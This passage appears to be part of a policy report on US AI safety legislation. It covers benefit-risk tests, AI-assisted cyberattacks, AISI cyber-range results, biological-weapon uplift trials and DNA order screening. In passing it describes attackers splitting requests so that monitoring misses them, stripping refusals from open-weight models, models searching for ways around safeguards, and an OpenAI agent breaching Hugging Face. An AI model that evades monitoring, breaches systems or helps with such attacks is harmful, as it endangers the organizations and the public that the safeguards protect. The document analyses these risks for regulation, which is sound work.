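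Some bills set no level of safety. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents. It would not require them to meet any particular standard. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Warner bills are mainly about testing, and a duty to test a model does not by itself set a passing result.

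| Proposal | Who decides how safe is safe enough | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, within the regulator's minimum requirements; for the largest developers, a licensed assessor also applies a benefit-risk test | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Hashim and colleagues |
| Anthropic's October draft | The developer, in its own safety plan; a federal judge could halt a model in extreme cases | Baker Botts |
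| EU code of practice, safety chapter | The developer, within the code's requirements and for a wider list of risks | CSIS |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, through standards that models must meet | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | The government, when it approves or refuses a release | Hashim and colleagues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department, for advanced models outside the ban | Tom's Guide |
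| Senate negotiators' draft | The developer at first, under a duty of care; the government could block some releases | Stan |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | The developer at first, under a duty of care toward users | Office of Sen. Blackburn |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody; the bill concerns reports | Gladewater Mirror |

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act describes a required result, but only for very large developers. Their precautions should be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for the private assessors those developers would have to hire.

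The Act gives no formula for weighing catastrophic risks against benefits, and it sets no dollar value for a death. The natural formula is to multiply the probability of each catastrophe by the loss it would cause, add up the results and compare the total with the benefits. Federal agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so that figure can serve as an illustration.

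A model with $20 billion in anticipated benefits and a 0.1% chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths has an expected death toll of 10 and an expected loss of $130 million, so it passes easily. If the same 0.1% chance applied to 10 million deaths, the expected death toll would rise to 10,000 and the expected loss to $130 billion, and the model would fail.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Probability | Expected loss | Against $20 billion of benefits |
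|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | $130 million | Passes |
| 10,000 | 10% | $13 billion | Passes |
| 10 million | 0.1% | $130 billion | Fails |
| 10 million | 0.01% | $13 billion | Passes |

The model in the second row, which has a one in ten chance of contributing to the deaths of 10,000 people, would pass the test because, on this reading, large enough benefits can outweigh any risk.

The last two rows show a more practical problem. With 10 million possible deaths, the model passes if the probability is below about 1 in 6,500 and fails if it is above, but nobody can measure such a probability for a new AI model. Under a standard statistical rule, n independent trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 6,500 from experience alone would therefore require releasing about 19,500 comparable models without a catastrophe. Developers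 can estimate the probability in other ways, such as by working out each step an attacker would have to complete, but these estimates depend on judgment. Experts' guesses about AI are not precise even to the nearest factor of ten. AP reported that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That guess concerns AI as a whole and not one model, but it is far above the test's limit of about 1 in 6,500.

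An assessor could probably defend a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 if they wanted to approve the model, or 1 in 1,000 if they wanted to reject it.

The benefits are also uncertain, and the Act does not set a baseline for measuring them. If customers could get most of the $20 billion from a rival's model that is already on sale, the new model might add only $1 billion. It would then fail the Act's test at a probability of catastrophe of 1 in 130,000 instead of 1 in 6,500. Every kind of benefit seems to count, but the only harms that count are catastrophic risks. Job losses and small-scale fraud are left out, although higher profits from the same activities might be included.

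The benefit-risk test is also weaker than ordinary negligence law in that a model can pass even if its developer skips a precaution worth its cost. In the first row, where the expected loss is $130 million, a $5 million monitoring system that halved the risk would prevent $65 million of expected loss. The developer should buy it under Hand's formula, but the model passes the FRONTIER Act's benchmark without it. Congress could easily correct this by requiring developers to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, whether or not the model would pass overall.

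A larger problem is that the July bill does not clearly require anyone to meet the benchmark. The penalties in its section on independent assessment cover failures such as not hiring an assessor, refusing access or not responding to a report, but they do not cover inadequate precautions. A company could receive a report that its precautions were too weak and respond by listing the steps it intended to take, and the government would have no obvious power to make it act faster until a catastrophe was imminent. Bullock found much the same problem in the June draft. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and strongly supports the bill, also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

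### Should the government set the standard now?

Twenty organizations and five individuals asked Senate leaders on September 16 to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. ARI (2026) published the letter, whose signers included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter cited whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents. It mainly argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to set the rules for their own products, and that voluntary transparency will fall short without binding federal standards.

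The usual reply is that the science is too young. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, made this case in July, before the letter. He argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, so "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Fathom prefers one broad public standard, with competing private assessors who improve their methods over time and lose their licenses if their work proves unreliable.

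Freedman is right that Congress should not write a particular test into a statute, since the test might be obsolete before the law took effect. But the coalition asked Congress to give the government the power to set standards, and an agency can revise its rules without a new vote in Congress. Freedman's reply also counts against the FRONTIER Act, because if experts know too little to write a specific standard, private assessors will struggle even more to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

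An agency could start with testable requirements. It might require that professional testers fail to get weapons instructions from a model within a set number of hours, or that a shutdown system work every time in a series of drills. Such tests would rule out some clearly unsafe models, which neither a vague framework nor an invented probability can do reliably, but passing them would not prove that the risk was below 1 in 6,500.

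The stronger objection is that an agency head who thinks the danger is exaggerated could issue very weak standards, and companies could then cite their compliance as proof of safety. Bullock noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Congress could limit the risk of weak standards by writing a few minimum requirements into the statute and letting the agency make them stricter but not looser.

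### Safety cases, aviation and nuclear power

A regulator can also require a company to prove that its product is safe and let the company choose how. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to submit a safety case for each installation, and the regulator had to accept it before the installation could operate.

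For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it through a paid service will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary skills. If it has them, the developer would need to show that safeguards stop people from using those skills and that thieves cannot copy the weights and remove the safeguards. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results, and that evidence rests on assumptions that a reviewer can challenge. For example, a reviewer might question whether the testers tried hard enough or whether the company will still run the same filters in six months.

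Writing the argument out helps expose weak assumptions about independence. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their errors are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 of those requests will get past both, but if the same trick defeats both filters, as many as 1 in 100 may get through, in which case the second filter adds nothing. Aviation and nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure and routinely look for it.

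Those industries also have numerical targets. US guidance for airliners treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour or lower. Nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. Engineers estimate the probability of such accidents by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the results, and investigators correct the estimates after accidents.

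AI developers cannot yet copy this calculation. Unlike a valve, an AI model can search for ways around its safety system, and its failure rate can change when someone posts a new prompt online. New models also arrive every few months, which leaves little time to collect a record on each one. The legal arrangement is easier to copy than the numbers. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers, so inconclusive evidence keeps it on the ground. The July FRONTIER Act has no similar rule, so a developer could release a model while its assessor was still unsure, and the uncertainty would not count against it.

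## Cyber misuse

Cyberattacks are the easiest harm on the FRONTIER Act's list to test for, because evaluators can let a model attack a practice network without hurting anyone. They are also awkward to regulate, because few people have an honest need for instructions on spreading a virus, but security engineers look for software flaws every day, and a rule that stopped models from finding flaws would take that tool away from them too.

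A cyber standard has to separate three uses of the same skills. An attacker can ask a model for help, such as a piece of malware, and then carry out the attack personally. An attacker can also name a target and leave the model to do the work. A security engineer can use the model to find weak spots in the company's own network before a criminal does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on its own cloud platform, and a frontier model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150 in model fees. The same report would have helped a criminal. How someone will use a model depends on who is asking and whose network it is, so no test of the model alone can show it.

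### Recorded attacks and the FRONTIER Act's definition

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them.

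Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Some took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold for later. The NCSC said the attackers exploited known weaknesses, using tools that gave them no abilities beyond those of an ordinary attacker. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions also appeared to be AI-enabled, but this case is weaker evidence because the government has not named the tools or methods.

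The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk fits these attacks badly, partly because the definitions section of the July House text defines neither "cyber weapon" nor "cyberattack". Suppose a court decided that four to six human decisions in a campaign were enough "meaningful human oversight" to take a cyberattack outside the definition. The developer's risk would then count only if the model gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and the NCSC's account suggests that models often don't.

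Congress could fix this by asking about uplift, meaning how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it. A model that lets one criminal do the work of fifty provides a lot of uplift, even if every technique it uses is in a textbook.

### A ransomware campaign against 400 hospitals

Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to break into 400 hospitals, lock their records and demand payment, and each hospital loses $3 million:

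400 × $3 million = $1.2 billion

This exceeds the Act's $1 billion threshold, but it might not qualify. If $1 million of each hospital's loss is income from cancelled operations, and a court decides that lost income is not a loss of property, the total falls to $800 million.

The single-incident rule could also exclude the campaign. A court would probably find one incident if the gang broke into a company that stores records for all 400 hospitals and locked all the records in one night, but it might find 400 if the gang attacked the hospitals one by one. Even if the attack were divided into just two incidents of 200 hospitals each, the $600 million loss in each would be too small to count. Deaths or serious injuries from delayed treatment could qualify without any property loss, and only 51 would be needed, about one for every eight hospitals, but they too would have to come from a single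 incident.

Whether the attack meets the definition also depends on what the model did. If it found an unknown flaw in hospital software, its help was not publicly available. If it adapted existing ransomware and wrote convincing emails to hospital staff, a developer could argue that this help was already publicly available. But if the gang left the model to run the whole attack unsupervised, public availability would probably not matter, because the Act treats unsupervised cyberattacks separately. A gang could therefore take the attack outside the definition by supervising its model closely, even if the attack locked the systems of the same 400 hospitals.

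A developer still could not leave ransomware out of its safety framework, because the worst version of the campaign is foreseeable and clearly qualifies. The ambiguity would cause more trouble after an attack, when the developer had to decide whether the attack was a critical safety incident that it had to report.

### Measuring capability and setting a trigger

To regulate these skills, the government or the developer has to measure them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, later completed the same test once.

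AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, and published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had network access but no login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

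| Test | Model | Successful runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | TechInformed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this network, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate there is at least 78%. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on the easier network, so its true rate there could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported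 that AISI had spent five months building this network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

These results are striking, but the network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said that the results do not show that a model could evade "a capable security operations team". He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The lack of defenders in the test is therefore little reassurance for a hospital with no security staff at night, for example.

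A regulator would need other tests as well. AISI measured what the models do alone, not how much they help a human attacker, and results vary with the task. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category.

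A statute then needs to set a level of capability at which extra duties begin. OpenAI calls its own version of this level "Critical." A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. "Many" and "hardened" are open to dispute. But when Astra did well in preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level and increased its testing of safeguards. Congress could copy that approach and apply the stricter duties unless the developer can show that a model is below the level.

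The bills differ on who would test models and who would set the levels. Large developers would do both under the July FRONTIER Act, but the SAFE AI Act would assign both to the government. Schiff's MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent verification organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency review models for serious cyber threats, MeriTalk reported.

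Whoever sets the level will have to revise it often. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks become about six times longer in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). The FRONTIER Act requires only a yearly review, which may be too slow.

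### Safeguards, users and monitoring

A developer can try to keep dangerous skills out of a model during training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after UK and US evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for offensive hacking, as The Decoder reported. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, and a similar version without the changes scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

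The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that succeeds four times in five is still very useful to an attacker. Hacking ability is hard to remove partly because it draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It wants to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it could release a more dangerous model each time a competitor did.

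Removing knowledge matters most for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can strip out refusals and run the model without the developer seeing what they do. A company that keeps its weights private can also filter requests, verify customers' identities and monitor for abuse. Monitoring helps because a criminal can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, and a developer that reviews all of an account's activity is more likely to notice the pattern.

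The July FRONTIER Act explicitly requires very little of this. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer judges whether its safeguards work, but the Act names no particular safeguard and does not require developers to verify customers. For very large developers, a licensed assessor would review "risk-monitoring", which could include monitoring for hacking. The Act's more specific emergency power would let the commerce secretary restrict a model for particular people, uses or means of access, so an order could limit the model to vetted defenders. But the secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and an ordinary rule on customer checks would be more useful because it would apply before that point.

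### Sharing flaws with defenders

The July FRONTIER Act does not require a developer whose model finds a flaw in another party's software to tell the software's maker. The Act's reports cover critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk, and an unused flaw is not a critical safety incident. The federal government instead has Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on July 14 under the June executive order and that a later president could close. The Treasury leads it, and it helps federal agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies find and fix flaws that AI models discover, according to Lau and colleagues.

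Congress could require AI developers to report software flaws promptly to the software's maker and, when the flaws threaten essential services, to the government too. Notifying only the government would be a mistake, since an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a flaw for its own use. Publication should usually wait until the flaw is repaired. Some flaws, particularly in cryptography, will take years to repair everywhere. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that the National Security Agency has just called discoveries by AI companies in that field, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

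Fixing vulnerabilities also takes staff. Haigh advised organizations to address them within hours, which most small hospitals cannot do. Senate appropriators have proposed at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing at civilian agencies, according to MeriTalk. At $168 a run, that would pay for almost 30,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, and the agencies would then have to fix whatever the models found.

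### Would limits hurt defenders more than attackers?

Limits on frontier models could leave defenders with worse tools than attackers, because criminals can use stolen accounts or open-weight models while honest engineers obey the rules. Supporters of open models point to a case in July, when an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face and defenders contained the breach with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Lau and colleagues reported that Nvidia and other companies cited the case when they launched an alliance to promote open security tools. An open model was useful in that emergency, but one case cannot show that limits generally hurt defenders more than attackers.

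Badly drafted limits could do this damage. The Indian Express reported that China's draft export controls would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities as well as AI that generates malware. Defenders need the discovery tools. But many organizations have more basic problems than access to a frontier model. In the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organizations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

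The main answer to the objection is tiered access, in which the public gets a model that refuses clearly offensive cyber work and vetted defenders get one that will do more. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reported that OpenAI planned such a program in December 2025, with different levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI also planned to block suspicious requests or send them to weaker models, and to scan some open-source projects for free.

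Deciding who qualifies for access is difficult. A bank can easily prove its identity, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them, and an organization dealing with a break-in has little time to apply. A statute could require developers to decide applications within a few days, let hospitals and utilities register before they need access, and allow approved security firms to act for small clients. Developers would still have to monitor vetted accounts, because attackers would want to steal them.

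The value of limiting access to private models depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber skills, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI says that by 2027 they might match the capabilities seen on Zero Energy, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The limits may therefore give defenders only about a year. That delay is useful if defenders get the strong models first and use the time to repair their systems, but a statute that restricted access without helping defenders would waste most of it.

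## Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Regulators can study real AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they know of no mass killing in which AI helped someone use a biological or chemical weapon. The evidence on this risk comes from experiments, and people who have read the same experiments disagree about how worried to be.

The bills single out these weapons because a small group could kill thousands of people with one. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and no chatbot can supply. A chemical attack generally needs a lot of the chemical to kill a lot of people. An infectious pathogen, however, multiplies by itself, and medical researchers buy much of the same equipment that an attacker would need. Biology therefore dominates the debate, even though successful biological attacks have been exceedingly rare. Transformer's *How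 worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says they are rare partly because people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the expertise. The fear is that AI will supply it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

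### Measuring uplift

The cheapest way to test a model is with a set of expert questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them. Hindustan Times reported that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%. Novices using models scored 28%. A model may be able to give the right answer, but a beginner has to ask the right question and notice when the reply is wrong.

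In a red-team exercise, people pose as attackers and write plans, which experts then judge. RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a model, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the models dated from summer 2023. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 found at most a mild effect that could have been due to chance, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). More recent exercises are more alarming but less controlled. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that a chatbot had suggested steps in an attack that he had not thought to ask about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Unlike a novice, Relman could judge which suggestions were good, and there was no comparison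 group.

Randomized trials solve the second problem by assigning access to the model at random. The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest one in a laboratory, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Novices spent eight weeks on tasks that modeled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the best models from three companies, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

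*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that average accuracy was about 17% with models and 5% without, so most answers were still wrong.

Developers also run trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the new model Beam or Kimi K3.

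| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND planning exercise | 15 teams | 2023 models and internet, or internet alone | No significant difference in plans | *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* |
| OpenAI planning test | 100 people | GPT-4 and internet, or internet alone | Mild improvement, not significant | *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* |
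| Active Site laboratory trial | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models and internet, or internet alone | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | Hong and colleagues |
| Scale AI and SecureBio computer tasks | 57 novices | Several 2025 models and internet, or internet alone | Estimated 4.16 times as accurate with models | Zhang and colleagues |
| Beam developer's trial | 20 novices | Beam or Kimi K3 | No significant difference | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

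The Beam report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot show this, because it compared the two models with each other and not with the internet. With 20 people, it could also easily have missed a real difference.

The Active Site result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double the success rate).

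### Is hands-on skill the real obstacle?

Skeptics argue that information was never the hard part. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly next to someone who knows how. In a second essay, Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that an attacker must get through a long chain of physical steps. Seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success give

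0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps would leave the overall odds extremely low. This is right, but small improvements at several steps multiply. If a model raised the chance of success at three of the steps to 70%, the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated, the overall chance would be 2.1%. If it did so at all seven, the overall chance would be 8.2%, about ten times the original figure. These numbers are only illustrative, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not cover the later steps of an attack.

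The trial gives the skeptics some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But 55% of the novices with only the internet learned to keep human cells alive and growing, which many people had expected to be hard without a mentor. That result fits the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that basic laboratory skills take weeks or months to learn. The paper argues that expert judgment takes years to develop but isn't needed for the simplest routes to misuse.

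Bad advice also explains part of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the hardest tasks. Sixty people with models got as far as requesting materials, and 12 of them succeeded (20%). But 31 of the 60 had chosen the wrong components or the wrong method, a mistake made at the computer. All 12 successes came from the 29 who chose correctly, a success rate of 41%. That rate may overstate how well novices in general would do in the laboratory, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful there. Still, the 2026 models they tested no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

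Studies should include people with scientific training as well as novices, because someone with a biology degree can spot a bad answer and already has some of the manual skills. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists planning a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with model access and 0.37 with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable. A regulator that waited for clear evidence that a model helps complete beginners would probably discover the danger too late.

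Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the risk of attacks by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Doubling that risk would still be very bad.

### The public-availability test

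The July FRONTIER Act counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", and companies already make a similar argument. When Relman and others described what chatbots had told them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, SFist reported.

It makes sense to exclude a model that repeats a textbook. The difficult case is a model that collects facts from forty papers, leaves out the dead ends, explains the rest to a beginner and helps when the experiment fails. Even if every fact is public, a library doesn't provide that help. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesized answer and searching for the pieces.

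The Act does not specify whether a court should judge the model's answer sentence by sentence or as a whole, and its wording could support either approach. The weapons clause refers to "assistance", which is a natural word for tutoring, and forty papers are arguably not in a "substantially similar form" to one clear guide. But the Act's separate exclusion for public material refers to "information", so a developer could produce a public source for each sentence of the answer.

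A regulator would also have to decide what counts as public. Papers behind a paywall, documents in Russian and a file that was online for a week in 2009 are all public in some sense, and arguing over each one would take too long. A better approach is to use the control group in an uplift trial as the baseline. If people with a search engine and plenty of time fail at a task that similar people complete with the model, the help was not publicly available in practice.

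The control group should not have access to AI. Active Site blocked even the AI summaries in search results. The Beam trial used Kimi K3 as its baseline, which is a reasonable way to measure how much one more release adds to the existing danger. But it would be a bad legal standard, because each new model could be a little more dangerous than the last and still pass. Congress could avoid both problems by replacing "not publicly available" with a test of material uplift over public sources other than AI.

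The test would still need a passing mark chosen in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* criticizes earlier studies for lacking well-defined criteria and proposes testing for material uplift in scenarios with at least 100 casualties. Congress would have to lower that figure to match the Act's threshold of 51 deaths or serious injuries.

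### Secret knowledge, safeguards and filtered data

Randomized trials are too slow to decide each release. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released better models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials about every six months to check how well the quicker tests work, and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. A statute could likewise use results on question sets to trigger its duties, and correct the question sets when trials show they are wrong.

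Some of the testing needs classified knowledge. A private evaluator cannot easily tell whether a model has worked out a secret detail of a nuclear weapon, and publishing the detail for evaluators to check against would reveal it to everyone. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check models for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's summary does not mention nuclear weapons, where secret knowledge matters most. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they use a third party to assess their safeguards, but its framework provisions do not require the third party to have a security clearance.

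Safeguards need separate tests, because a model that contains the knowledge needed to make a weapon may still be safe to offer if nobody can extract it. Safeguards have worked poorly so far. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from mid-2025 models despite the safeguards. A standard could require professional testers to spend a fixed number of hours trying to break the safeguards, and require the developer to fix any weaknesses they find before release.

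It should also measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking several models about a way of preparing patient samples for genetic sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the open-weight models all answered, and an expert graded the best answers at 85%. This was a single question, but it shows that a safeguard can inconvenience a scientist without stopping an attacker, who could use the open models too.

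Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This ought to work better for biology than for hacking, because a model can be an excellent programmer without having read much about pathogens. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the missing material. Reasoning ability may also weaken this safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* suggests that its models design proteins by drawing on mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology, and no developer will remove those subjects.

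### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who gets past all of an AI model's safeguards still needs materials. Laboratories often order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, so a supplier can check whether an order resembles a known pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks work no matter which AI model the customer used, including one from abroad.

Screening DNA orders was voluntary when federal guidance began in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how Biden's 2023 order made it a condition of federal research funding and a Trump order canceled that requirement in 2025. A replacement policy came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers,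 which must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and report any they flag. Violators can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its main weakness is that a privately funded buyer can ignore it. It also leaves out the DNA-printing machines that laboratories already own, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in the Chinese report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). A bill that Sen. Tom Cotton introduced in January would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Some suppliers want such a law. Gammack, who runs one, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that skips screening may win the order.

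AI makes the screening harder because a model can redesign a protein so that its sequence no longer looks like the original. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs, all patched to catch such redesigns, on short fragments of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still calls for new methods that can keep up with AI design.

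A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders would probably do more good for the burden it imposes than anything else Congress could do in this field. The burden would fall on a fairly small industry, parts of which have asked for such a law, and screening would help even if every AI safeguard failed. It would not stop someone who obtained a pathogen without ordering DNA, so it cannot replace duties on AI developers.

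### Specialized biology models

Some of the most relevant AI systems are biological models rather than chatbots. In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that their Evo models had helped design 16 working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses are harmless to people and could become useful medicines, but a weapons law should address the general ability to design working viruses.

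The FRONTIER Act would not cover Evo, which is not a general-purpose model and also falls far below the computation threshold. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 4 × 10^10 parameters and trained on about 9.3 × 10^12 letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

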